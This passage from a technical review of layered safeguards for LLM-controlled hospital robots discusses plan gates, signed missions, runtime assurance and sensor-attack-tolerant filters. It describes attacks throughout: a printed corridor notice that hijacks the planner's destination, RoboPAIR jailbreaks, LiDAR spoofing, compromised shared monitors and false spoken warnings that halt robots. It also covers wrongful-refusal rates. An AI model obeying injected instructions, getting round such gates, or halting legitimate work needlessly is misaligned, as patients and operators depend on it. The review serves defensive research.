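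Two goals of their design are also in tension. They want the guardrail to be independent of the models it monitors, with separate parameters and training objectives and as little shared data as possible. They also want planners to learn which actions the gates will reject, so that the robot wastes less time on bad plans. But a planner trained against a gate may learn which unsafe actions the gate misses instead of learning what is safe. The hospital could guard against this by keeping one check out of the planner's training.

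Kim and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to ensure if the guardrail also uses a large model, and they call for ways to measure it. One direct way is to run the same attacks on the planner and the gate together. If the planner fails on 40% of attacks and the gate misses 10% of harmful plans, 4% of attacks should succeed if the failures are independent. If 8% succeed, shared weaknesses have doubled the risk.

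In their survey, Feng and colleagues propose a "co-protection" loop that comes closer to joining the cyber and physical domains. The loop checks that information stays trustworthy between the sensors and the motors, and blocks, changes or rolls back an unsafe command before the robot moves. It also separates reasoning from the authority to act, so a plan or update from the cloud cannot move the robot just because it came from an approved service. The evidence comes from separate studies of the loop's parts, and Feng and colleagues do not specify what the robot should do if, for example, the network looks normal but the motion does not.

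Developers have also produced layered designs. When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it described models that judge whether an action is safe in context and work with conventional controllers that avoid collisions and limit contact forces. Kim and colleagues cite a rule from that project, that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, as one that physical limits alone cannot express. This approach covers both the meaning of a task and the robot's motion, but the announcement did not explain how a sign of network intrusion would affect either.

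NVIDIA's Halos, announced the same month for self-driving cars, covers chips, software, simulation and inspection. The company's inspection lab considers functional safety and cyber security together while engineers design and approve a product. A shared record would extend this to when the machine is working.

### The shared monitor as a target

One objection to a shared record is that an attacker who controls it could defeat every safeguard at once. Feng and colleagues give this some support, noting that software and wireless safety interfaces can themselves become attack surfaces.

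The danger depends largely on what the record is allowed to do. Suppose that three independent checks together let 0.1% of attacks through, and that engineers add a shared monitor that can overrule all three. If 1% of attacks compromise the monitor, about 1.1% of attacks now succeed, 11 times as many as without the monitor.

The record should therefore be able to tighten limits but never relax the ones built into each gate. Even if the record marked every input as trustworthy, the plan gate would still reject a forbidden delivery and the controller would still enforce its maximum speed. A compromised record could then remove only the protection it adds.

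Lifting a temporary restriction is harder to secure. If the robot has slowed down because the record marks its LiDAR as doubtful, an intruder could erase that entry and restore normal speed. The robot should return to normal only after an independent check, such as a comparison with a fixed marker at its charging dock. Each monitor should also sign its own entries and be unable to change other monitors' entries, so that an intruder who controls the communications monitor cannot clear a warning about the robot's balance.

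Even if the shared record can only tighten limits, an attacker can still fill it with false warnings until every robot in the hospital slows almost to a stop. A nurse may then have to carry an urgent sample by hand. Each robot's controller should decide how to comply with each restriction while keeping the robot balanced, and hand over to a backup controller if necessary. The hospital also needs a way to run the robots without the shared record, at low speed and under supervision, while someone investigates.

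The links to the record create another risk, because they connect parts of the robot that network zones would otherwise keep apart. An intruder on the Wi-Fi side might use the record to reach the motion computer. A link that physically carries data only from the monitors to the record would prevent someone who takes over the record from using that link to reach the monitors. The record should send the controller only a few fixed values, such as a speed limit, which the controller can check against an allowed range. The record should also store labels and measurements instead of camera images and conversations, which would be worth stealing even to an attacker who didn't want to control the robot.

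## Checking a plan before the robot acts on it

A plan gate can use the shared record to identify doubtful inputs, but it still has to check whether each action in the plan is safe and whether someone with authority approved it.

### A safe delivery to the wrong station

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot ordered to carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera records a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The language planner treats the notice as new orders and changes the route. The new route is clear and the speed is within its limit, so a gate that checks only safety accepts the plan, even though nobody with authority chose Station 103.

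Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. A robot could also carefully carry the wrong container, or film a private office on a trip that required only navigation. "Safe" here describes only the action itself, because harm may follow later, for example if a patient near Station 101 misses a dose.

An approved action can still be unsafe, because the corridor may have changed since the approval. The safety and authority checks also need different information, because safety depends on the state of the corridor and authority depends on who gave which order.

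The planner should only propose actions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) assigns a separate software layer to decide whether an action may proceed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's role and abilities do not give it permission to act. For example, a prompt that describes the robot as a pharmacy courier may influence its plans, but it doesn't set a limit that software can enforce.

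### Turning a general rule into a check

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to turn general rules such as "do not harm anyone" into precise constraints for the place where the robot is working. It has five steps:

1. A designer writes general rules in plain language and describes the robot's skills. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
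2. The robot supplies a map of nearby places and objects, and of the paths between them.
3. A second language model applies each rule to the map, reasoning step by step. It never receives the user's request, which keeps jailbreaks away from it.
4. This model writes the results in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over the course of a plan.
5. Ordinary software converts the constraints into an automaton, a set of states connected by actions, and traces the plan through it. The plan passes if it ends in an accepting state.

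In the hospital, two of the constraints might be

G(¬goto(isolation_room)) and G(goto(fire_exit) → F(¬goto(fire_exit))).

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". The first constraint keeps the robot out of the isolation room. The second allows it to go to the fire exit but requires it to go somewhere else later. Neither constraint prevents it from leaving a trolley at the exit.

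Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last step as repairing an unsafe plan while keeping as much of it as possible. But the algorithm they print is simpler, returning an acceptable plan unchanged and replacing any other plan with the safety constraints. Constraints like the two above do not include steps for delivering the medicine, so a rejected plan would probably stop the task until the planner produced another.

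The researchers tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner and 70 harmful requests, each in three simulated settings. The table shows how often harmful plans went ahead.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's decisions | Not applicable | 2.5% |
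| RoboPAIR, with access to its map and constraints too | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The planner still completed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. In one of these tests, the planner was ordered to find a person and hit them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard allowed the search. It added a constraint once the robot had found someone.

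### When the constraint itself is wrong

RoboGuard comes with a proof that its last step always enforces the constraints, whatever the planner proposes, so its failures come from the language model that writes those constraints. Removing that model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests.

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) re-tested RoboGuard with 70 attacks based on the same harmful behaviours. Four attacks (5.7%) got through, or seven (10%) when the attacker could see RoboGuard's constraints. These rates are about twice the original ones, but with so few attacks the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers were presenting a rival system.

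In the re-test, every harmful plan that passed was traced to a wrongly written constraint. In one example, the danger was an oven left on with its door open, but the model wrote a constraint that forbade switching the oven *off*. The automaton enforced this correctly, and the dangerous plan passed. In another, the constraints required a carbon monoxide detector to end up on a closet shelf, which was the attacker's goal. The original design keeps the user's request away from the model that writes the constraints, so the re-test may have used a different set-up.

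Newer models may not solve this problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether those models had the right meaning. The same overview describes SELP, which samples several translations of a command and takes a vote. Voting removes occasional slips but not a mistake that most of the samples share. For permanent features such as fire exits, an engineer could read each constraint once, and the hospital could then reuse it.

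An inaccurate map causes the same kind of failure. If the robot has not detected a person, the map gives RoboGuard no basis for a constraint about them. Text from a sign could also reach the shielded model if the mapping software copied it into the map.

### Guards, invariants and abort conditions

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that starts by checking the command, before there is a plan. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and what is known about the person the robot serves. Software then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote beforehand.

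Fixed rules then decide what happens to the command. SafeGate rejects it if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers to a person if critical information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise it authorises the command and combines the matching templates into a "task safety contract". If the hospital robot were carrying hot tea to a patient, its contract might contain:

- a guard, which must be true before a particular action: the patient is holding the cup before the robot lets go
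- an invariant, which must stay true throughout: the lid is on
- an abort condition, which stops the task at once: the cup tilts by more than 20°.

SafeGate first works through the plan symbolically, updating the positions of the robot, objects and people after each step, and rejects a plan that would break the contract. During the task, it checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both before and after. This leaves a gap during long actions. If the cup tips over early in a 20-second walk, SafeGate may not detect it until the walk ends, so the tilt limit also needs a faster check on the robot.

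After a violation, SafeGate halts the task and rejects all further actions, and the planner cannot override this. For a two-legged robot, the halt must not stop the balance controller.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with other systems on 230 commands. "Alone" in the table means a language model with a prompt and no other safeguards.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
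|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

RoboGuard's 39% is far worse than its rate in either of the other tests. This may be partly because it had to judge commands in the comparison, whereas it normally checks plans. Its few rules may also leave gaps. In a separate simulation of 30 hazardous tasks, it accepted 28, including every task where the danger came from missing information or later consequences.

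SafeGate's results need similar caution. Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates and supplied the benchmark. The fixed rules can act only on hazards that the language model has found, and if it misses one, the default is to authorise the command. The benchmark covers only the decision to accept a command. The researchers tested the contracts on a real robot but report only qualitative results, so nobody knows how often the guards, invariants and abort conditions would prevent an accident.

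A plan may also be impossible to carry out, and Feng and colleagues point out that text guardrails don't check for this. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate that blocks actions whose preconditions are false, such as putting something into a closed container. The gate stopped 206 such actions across four models and 38 tasks. In a separate test on 305 tasks, it did not make the planners better at choosing the right goal.

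### Tying each action to a signed mission

None of these checks would reliably stop the delivery to Station 103, because they do not establish who chose the destination. AuthGuard-R establishes this with a signed mission, a structured record of what the operator allowed. A language model may help draft the mission, but the operator has to confirm the structured version before signing. The table shows how the signed mission applies to the delivery.

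| Part of the mission | Example | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | This delivery robot | Use of the mission by a stronger robot |
| Actions and tools | Walking, carrying, obstacle sensors | Video recording |
| Object | One numbered package | A similar package |
| Places | Pharmacy, public corridor, Station 101 | Station 103 |
| Limits | A maximum speed | A faster delivery |
| Expiry | 14:30 | Use of the mission later in the day |
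| One-time number | Valid for one delivery | A repeat of a completed mission |

A software authorisation gate converts each action the planner proposes into a standard form and compares it with the mission. If a detail is missing or ambiguous, the gate rejects the action or asks for clarification. An action goes ahead only if both this gate and an independent safety gate accept it. If either gate crashes, the controller must not fall back on the planner's raw output.

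AuthGuard-R also records the provenance of each field in an action, which is more precise than giving a whole prompt one trust score. Only an operator or supervisor may set the destination. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, while text from a camera counts only as an observation. In the Station 103 case, the list of places alone would block the change, but provenance matters more when permission depends on circumstances. If the mission lets the robot return to its dock when the battery is low, the battery reading must come from the battery sensor, not from a sign or a passer-by.

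Risky actions need more than one person's approval. AuthGuard-R assigns each action a risk score and sets two thresholds. An action below the lower threshold needs one approval, an action between the thresholds needs two, and an action above the higher threshold needs approval from a set number of authorised people. Walking along a public corridor might need only the operator's approval, while entering a restricted area would also need a supervisor's. Each approval should cover one action in one version of the mission, so permission to enter one restricted room does not apply to the others. The hospital should set the lower threshold high enough that staff rarely see a request.

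The gate also keeps a log in which every entry depends on the one before:

*L*ᵢ = H(*L*ᵢ₋₁, mission, action, state, time, decision, evidence).

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. This makes the log useful after an accident. An intruder could still delete the whole log or write a new one, so the gate regularly signs the latest fingerprint or deposits it with a separate service. Entries made since the last deposit remain unprotected.

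### The trial of 240 attacks

Chepuri and Srivastava tested AuthGuard-R with two language models as planners. The attacks placed false instructions in text that appeared to come from a camera, a microphone or a printed note. Some attacks used fixed templates, while another model revised others after each reply.

| Planner | Attack | Planner followed it | AuthGuard-R rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
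| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners followed 109 of the 240 attacks, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. This result excludes the other 131 attacks because they led to no unauthorised action reaching the gate. In a separate test with 11 handwritten unauthorised actions, a safety gate alone accepted all 11, but the two gates together rejected them all.

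The gate had no misses in 109 trials, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of no misses would be (1 − 0.027)¹⁰⁹, or about 5%. This bound assumes that the trials are independent and represent the attacks a hospital would face.

They are probably neither. The attacks came from six categories, with ten runs for each combination of planner and method, and many runs tested nearly the same change. If the 109 actions amount to only 20 different cases, the limit rises to about 14%. Neither planner followed the attacks that tried to activate a forbidden tool, so the live trial did not test the gate against them.

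In an early run, the gate accepted an unauthorised return to base. The mission was supposed to let the robot return only when its battery was low, but nobody had encoded that condition. Once the researchers added it, the gate rejected the same action.

The trial ran entirely in software that handles symbolic actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. They have not yet run AuthGuard-R in a full simulator or a ROS 2 control loop, so the trial does not show how it would handle late messages, failed actions or a robot that is already moving.

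### What the cryptography proves

With cryptographic signatures, an attacker who lacks the operator's key has almost no chance of forging a mission that the gate will accept, or of changing a signed one unnoticed. The attacker also has almost no chance of forging or altering a group approval without stealing enough of the approvers' keys, or of secretly changing the part of the log whose fingerprint is stored elsewhere.

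Other guarantees also depend on ordinary engineering. Expiry requires a clock that an intruder cannot set back. The one-time number works only if the robot keeps a record of completed missions, so restoring that record from an old backup could make a used mission valid again. The conversion to a standard form has to give different movements different descriptions, or the gate may approve the wrong one.

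Cryptography doesn't correct perception errors. If the robot is at Station 103 but estimates that it is at Station 101, the gate will approve handing over a package meant for Station 101. If this happened on one trip in 1,000 and the hospital's robots made 100 trips a day, a package would go to the wrong station every ten days on average, even though every signature was valid. Scanning a code at the station before the handover would help far more than using a longer key.

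The mission must also match what the operator intended, because AuthGuard-R will enforce a wrong destination or an overly broad list of rooms, just as RoboGuard enforced the wrong constraint about the oven. Before signing, the operator should therefore see a short summary that highlights unusual permissions, since this is the last point when a person can easily notice the mistake.

### Wrongful refusals and unclear requests

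A gate has to accept valid actions as well as stop attacks, because one that rejected everything would keep patients from getting their medicine. AuthGuard-R accepted all seven valid actions in its hand-written test. This is weak evidence, because a gate that wrongly refused a third of valid actions would still have a 6% chance of accepting all seven.

SafeGate's larger test gives a better idea of how often it would delay safe commands. If the hospital gives its robots 200 safe commands a day and they resemble the benchmark, SafeGate would hold up about 14 of them, mostly to ask a question. GPT-4o alone would hold up about 96 to ask a question. But SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, for which the benchmark treats asking as the correct response. GPT-4o did so on 91%, partly because it asked so often in general. Obi and colleagues suggest that SafeGate could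 resolve some of the ambiguous commands it didn't ask about by reasoning, though they admit that its deferrals need more work.

Questions about an instruction are easiest to settle before anyone signs the mission. "Bring the package to the office" should not become a mission until the operator has said which package and which office. During the trip, the robot should ask only about what nobody could have known beforehand, such as a closed station.

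Sometimes only part of a request is harmful. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 long instructions, most of which mixed ordinary steps with a dangerous one. RoboGuard handled 16% of these correctly, because it accepts or rejects a plan as a whole. RuleGraph, the system Taheri and colleagues built, removes the harmful part and plans the rest. It handled 84% correctly, let no attack through, and completed all 40 instructions in a separate safe set. It relies on language models to judge each plan and can take up to seven rounds per rule, so it suits a robot waiting at its dock better than one in a busy corridor.

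Another way to reduce refusals is to drop rules that cause too many. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a system that learns new temporal-logic constraints from unsafe behaviour and removes those that apply too often. In a hospital, an attacker might exploit this by repeating a forbidden request until the system removed the rule against it.

False alarms are harder to handle. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) shows that short spoken safety alerts can make a robot halt when there is no hazard. Filtering out words such as "stop" would also remove genuine warnings. The defences in that study reduced hard stops but led to other delays, such as endless waiting. A signed mission does not solve this either, because anyone should be able to stop the robot. The hospital can limit the delay by having the robot pause and check its surroundings, then call a nurse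 if it finds no hazard.

### Missions that change midway

If Station 101 really is closed, an operator signs a new version of the mission that sends the robot to Station 103, the gate cancels the old version, and the log links the two. The notice in the corridor can prompt the robot to request a new version, but it cannot replace the operator's signature. Chepuri and Srivastava propose testing every false change alongside an identical one with a valid signature, since a gate that rejected both would also block the ward's legitimate work.

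If the robot breaks down, another robot cannot use its mission. The operator can sign a new one, or the hospital could adapt a method from *AgentCap* (2026), a design for software agents. *AgentCap* lets an agent pass on a signed permission for the same action and resource, but the agent cannot extend the expiry time or increase the number of uses. The second robot could then finish the delivery with no more authority than the first robot had.

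Cancelling a mission in the middle of an action is harder. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends testing whether agent protocols can handle it, and calls for research on reconciling the policies of several people in authority. If a nurse cancels a delivery while a patient is taking a cup from the robot's hand, rejecting every further action could leave the robot gripping the cup while the patient pulls. AuthGuard-R allows for a small set of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or returning to a marked safe position. The hospital would also have to add ways to end ordinary tasks, so that the robot can finish a handover or put the cup down before it obeys the cancellation.

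## Limiting motion and choosing a safe response

A plan gate can approve a handover, but it can't keep the robot's arm from moving too fast while the patient takes the cup, so movement limits have to act on every command within milliseconds.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

Runtime assurance is a design in which a trusted monitor can switch control from an unverified controller to a simpler backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with the rescue of a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turning F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. In the hospital robot, the learned software that makes it walk would be the unverified controller, as the pilot was in the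 F-16.

A common version, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a capable but not fully verified main controller, a simple, verified backup, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers can update the main controller without verifying the other two parts again, though Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds its runtime layer on Simplex because testing before release cannot cover every situation.

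The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. A car going 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. The module therefore checks whether the robot is in the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the robot out of danger from then on.

If the safe set is small, the backup takes over early and often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) enlarge the safe set for mobile robots by providing several backups and switching between them as the situation changes. They report that the design stayed safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

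Verifying a backup in advance is especially hard for a walking robot, because its balance controller may itself be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof with checks at runtime. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The case studies cover collisions and coordination, so they don't show that the method can keep a robot upright.

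The guarantee also depends on the computer that runs the software. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), Simplex protects a machine only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, and an operating-system fault can crash either of them. An intruder with root access could also crash them deliberately, so both need to run on a separate computer with its own power supply and inertial sensor.

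### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole command, but often a small correction is enough. A control barrier function, *h*, gives each state of the robot a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every command to satisfy

*h*′ ≥ −α(*h*),

where *h*′ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the boundary it may not go any further. Some older conditions never let *h* fall at all, which would forbid the robot to approach anyone.

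The hospital's rule for approaching patients is a condition of this kind, with *h* = *d* − 1.2 and α(*h*) = *h*/2. If the patient stands still, the distance *d* shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ (*d* − 1.2)/2.

In each control cycle, the safety filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to *h*′(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

Here *x* is the robot's state, *u*₀ is the main controller's command and *u* is the corrected command. Suppose the robot is 2 m from a patient and the controller commands 0.8 m/s towards the patient and 0.3 m/s sideways. The condition allows an approach speed of at most 0.4 m/s, so the filter halves the commanded approach speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

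Ames and colleagues prove that any continuous controller meeting the condition keeps the robot in the safe set. If noise pushes the robot out, the controller brings it back. The hospital's rule lacks this second property because it never commands backward motion.

The proof depends on an accurate model and a correct estimate of the robot's state. The motors must also be strong enough. Near a wall, the filter may require more braking than they can deliver, and the optimisation then has no solution. Engineers can avoid this by including the stopping distance in *h*.

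Researchers disagree about which design gives smoother motion. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter (abrupt changes in the command) and recommend optimisation as a remedy, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of safety filters. Engineers would have to test both designs on the actual robot, since abrupt changes in joint torque could upset its balance.

### Contact limits near people

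A robot can't hand someone a cup while keeping its distance, so its limits near people have to cover contact. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative industrial robots, gives contact limits for 29 parts of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, explains how to apply them.

The robot must stay within limits on both force and pressure. A sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit with little force. A padded arm spreads the force but may still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. The guidance also distinguishes bumping, when the person can move away, from clamping, when they can't. Designers should rule out contact with the head and, if they can't rule out clamping entirely, limit it to the arms and hands. A trapped person must have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

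A force limit often works as a speed limit. In a simple model, a part with effective mass *m* that hits a spring of stiffness *k* at speed *v* produces a peak force of

*F* = *v*√(*km*).

DGUV recommends a spring of 25 N/mm to represent the chest in tests. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 0.5 m/s would hit it with a peak force of 250 N, and halving the speed would halve the force.

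Hospitals should treat the published limits cautiously. The guidance covers industrial robots and excludes service and medical ones. A limit based on a worker's pain threshold may also be too high for a patient with fragile bones. A separate DGUV report calls the existing limits preliminary because they come from a literature survey, and proposes replacements based on tests with more than 100 people.

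### When a correct filter still lets the robot hit someone

Suppose the hospital robot walks at 1 m/s towards a patient who is standing still. It needs 0.2 s to react, brakes at 2 m/s² and should stop 0.3 m away. The filter must trigger braking at a distance of

1 × 0.2 + 1²/(2 × 2) + 0.3 = 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.75 m.

Now suppose an attacker spoofs the LiDAR so that it overstates the distance by 0.5 m. When the reading falls to 0.75 m, the patient is only 0.25 m away. The robot covers 0.20 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 0.05 m, and it hits the patient at

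√(1² − 2 × 2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.9 m/s.

The filter behaved as proved, but the proof applies to the distance reported to the filter, which was still half a metre at the moment of impact.

If the robot weighs 47 kg, like the Unitree H1, it has about 19 J of kinetic energy at that speed. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft standard for machines in general, allows at most 0.18 J/cm² in its mildest class of impact. If the patient absorbed all the energy, the contact would have to cover more than 100 cm² to meet that limit.

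A patient walking towards the robot at 1 m/s also covers 0.7 m while the robot reacts and brakes, so even with an accurate sensor, the robot would have to start braking at 1.45 m.

### Filters that allow for false readings

The simplest protection is a wider margin. If the LiDAR may overstate distances by up to 0.5 m, the filter can subtract 0.5 m from every reading, so that it triggers braking at a reading of 1.25 m. This slows the robot considerably. When the LiDAR reading for a person is 1 m, the robot could approach at 1.3 m/s without the subtraction but only at 0.6 m/s with it. It would also have to stop at a reading of 0.8 m, which is probably too far away to hand over a cup.

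Redundant sensors can reduce that problem. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker controls up to a certain number of a drone's sensor signals, but that nobody knows which. Their filter leaves out each possible group of attacked signals in turn and uses the other recent readings and the commands to calculate where the drone could be. It discards a group if the readings outside it contradict each other. It then chooses the command closest to the original that is safe for every remaining position, with an extra margin for noise.

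In a test of the secure filter, a real drone had to stay inside a 6 m square while one position signal was altered in four ways. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square in three of the four attacks: a constant false value, a scaled value, and a shift of 1.5 m. The secure filter brought it back each time, although it flew a more cautious path after the shift.

The test was easier than a real attack because the second set of signals was an exact copy of the first until the researchers altered it. The proof also assumes that a safe command always exists. If the filter found none, the drone was to switch to zero velocity, which works for a machine that can hover. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions that guarantee safety for simpler systems with no measurement noise.

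*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) uses learned barrier functions, and its guarantee also requires one command that is safe under every attack pattern it covers. A walking robot may have no such command. Suppose someone pushes the hospital robot and it has to take a step. If one plausible set of readings shows a patient where its foot would land, and another shows that only that step would prevent a fall, no command is safe in both cases.

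In the stopping example, if the robot also had an accurate camera alongside the spoofed LiDAR, the filter would use the shorter distance and trigger braking at the correct 0.75 m. But an attacker could exploit the same rule to halt the robot by making one sensor report an obstacle that isn't there.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex from control to perception, using a safety layer that cooperates with the learned one. The paper favours different algorithms or types of sensor over copies of one design, to reduce common-cause failures.

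### Why stopping is not always safe

Cutting the power is a sensible emergency stop for many machines, but a two-legged robot without power falls quickly because its balance time constant is about 0.3 s. If the 47 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.75 m, the fall releases about 350 J, roughly 18 times the energy of the collision at 0.9 m/s.

Freezing the joints is dangerous too. According to the pendulum model, a robot moving at 1 m/s has to place a foot about 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. If it freezes with that foot in the air, it tips over the other foot. A stop command therefore has to let the balance controller finish the step.

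DGUV's brake-release switch frees a worker whose hand is trapped, but on a robot that is helping a patient out of bed, releasing the brakes could drop the patient. The robot must keep holding the patient, within the contact limits, until another person or the bed takes the weight.

Aviation faces a similar problem because an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe backup controllers that fly an aircraft in safe circles, and others that put a spacecraft into a safe orbit. For the hospital robot, a safe state could be standing with both feet planted, leaning against a wall, or sitting. The right choice depends on the circumstances. For example, sitting in a doorway during a fire is unsafe because the robot could block people's escape.

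They also require viability, which means each action must leave at least one safe action available later. The hospital robot should therefore keep enough charge to sit down and lift a patient only if its backup controller can lower them.

### A graded response

The robot has several options between carrying on and switching off. The table is a proposal for the hospital robot, based on reasoning rather than a trial.

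| Response | Evidence that should trigger it | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A single warning, even from an untrusted source | Deliveries take longer |
| Ask a person | Doubt about an order or its sender, but no immediate danger | Staff get too many questions |
| Drop network input | Motor commands from an unknown device, or repeats of old commands | Remote staff can't help |
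| Change controller | Motion that doesn't match the commands, or a state near the edge of the backup's safe set | An unnecessary switch disturbs the gait |
| Sit or brace | Failing balance sensors, a nearly empty battery, or a backup controller close to its limits | The robot blocks the way |
| Cut power | The robot is fully supported, or its motors are injuring someone and nothing gentler has worked | An upright robot falls |

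The robot need not try these responses in order. A nurse may take a minute to answer a question, but a robot that starts to lose its balance has to switch controllers within milliseconds. Bypassing the network helps only if the network is causing the problem, so a slipping foot alone doesn't justify it.

The evidence required to trigger a safe response should depend on how disruptive a false alarm would be. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lifts, where people can take the stairs after a false alarm, with Auto GCAS, which one pilot thought colleagues would switch off after a single unnecessary climb. A few needless slowdowns do little harm, but if the robot sits down for no reason every afternoon, ward staff will look for a way to disable that function.

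A response can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Auto GCAS does not act if a system it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Likewise, before the hospital robot sits down, it needs a reliable estimate of its tilt, perhaps from the pressure under its feet.

The design must also specify when to return to normal operation. An unlatched system hands control back as soon as the robot is safe again, whereas a latched one waits until a separate condition is met. Slowing down for a person can be unlatched. A switch to the backup should last at least until the robot is standing steadily. After a suspected intrusion, the network should stay off until someone has inspected the robot. Without latching, an attacker could make the robot switch back and forth.

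### When safeguards conflict

An attacker who can't make a robot dangerous may still be able to stop it from working. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* tested false spoken warnings on four models that controlled a simulated household robot. The five most effective warnings halted the robot in 68% of trials on average. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced this to 12%, but every model then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards.

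With this defence, Qwen3-VL halted in 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings instead of working. It also did this when there was no attack, so the false warnings accounted for only about 32 percentage points of the disruption.

The attack was stronger when the false warnings differed. One false warning made GPT-5-Nano decide to halt the robot in 65% of trials, the same warning twice in 69%, and two different warnings in 97%. The models may have treated the different warnings as independent evidence, although both came from the same source. This is similar to treating two alarms caused by one dirty LiDAR lens as separate faults. The tests covered only the models' decisions and didn't involve a physical robot.

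The study recommends handling safety-critical warnings outside the language model. If the hospital robot has paused after a spoken warning and found no hazard, it could continue at 0.3 m/s and treat further warnings from unidentified voices as coming from one source. A 120 m trip would then take just under 7 minutes instead of just over 2, and the attacker could not delay it much further. But the robot could also keep moving despite a genuine warning about a hazard it can't sense, such as a gas leak. An emergency button, or a warning from a nurse with a badge, should therefore keep it stopped.

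Chepuri and Srivastava recommend reporting safety, authorisation and task completion separately, so that a defence doesn't appear secure merely because it stops the robot.

Login requirements can lock out the people who most urgently need access. A firefighter has no hospital badge but may have to move the robot out of a doorway, and a nurse may need to free a patient's sleeve when the badge reader is broken. The robot needs a physical control that works without a login but can only make it safer, for example by slowly loosening its grip or letting someone push it aside while it balances. The robot should sound an alarm when someone uses this control. A visitor could misuse it to interrupt a delivery, but letting a trapped person get free matters more. If the robot is supporting someone, the control should loosen the grip only on a second press, made once helpers have taken the person's weight.

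Disconnecting the robot from the network keeps an intruder out, but it also blocks the technician who could diagnose the fault and cuts off the ceiling cameras. A separate transmitter could send the robot's position and condition without accepting any commands. The robot should also have a light and a loudspeaker so it can call for help without the network.

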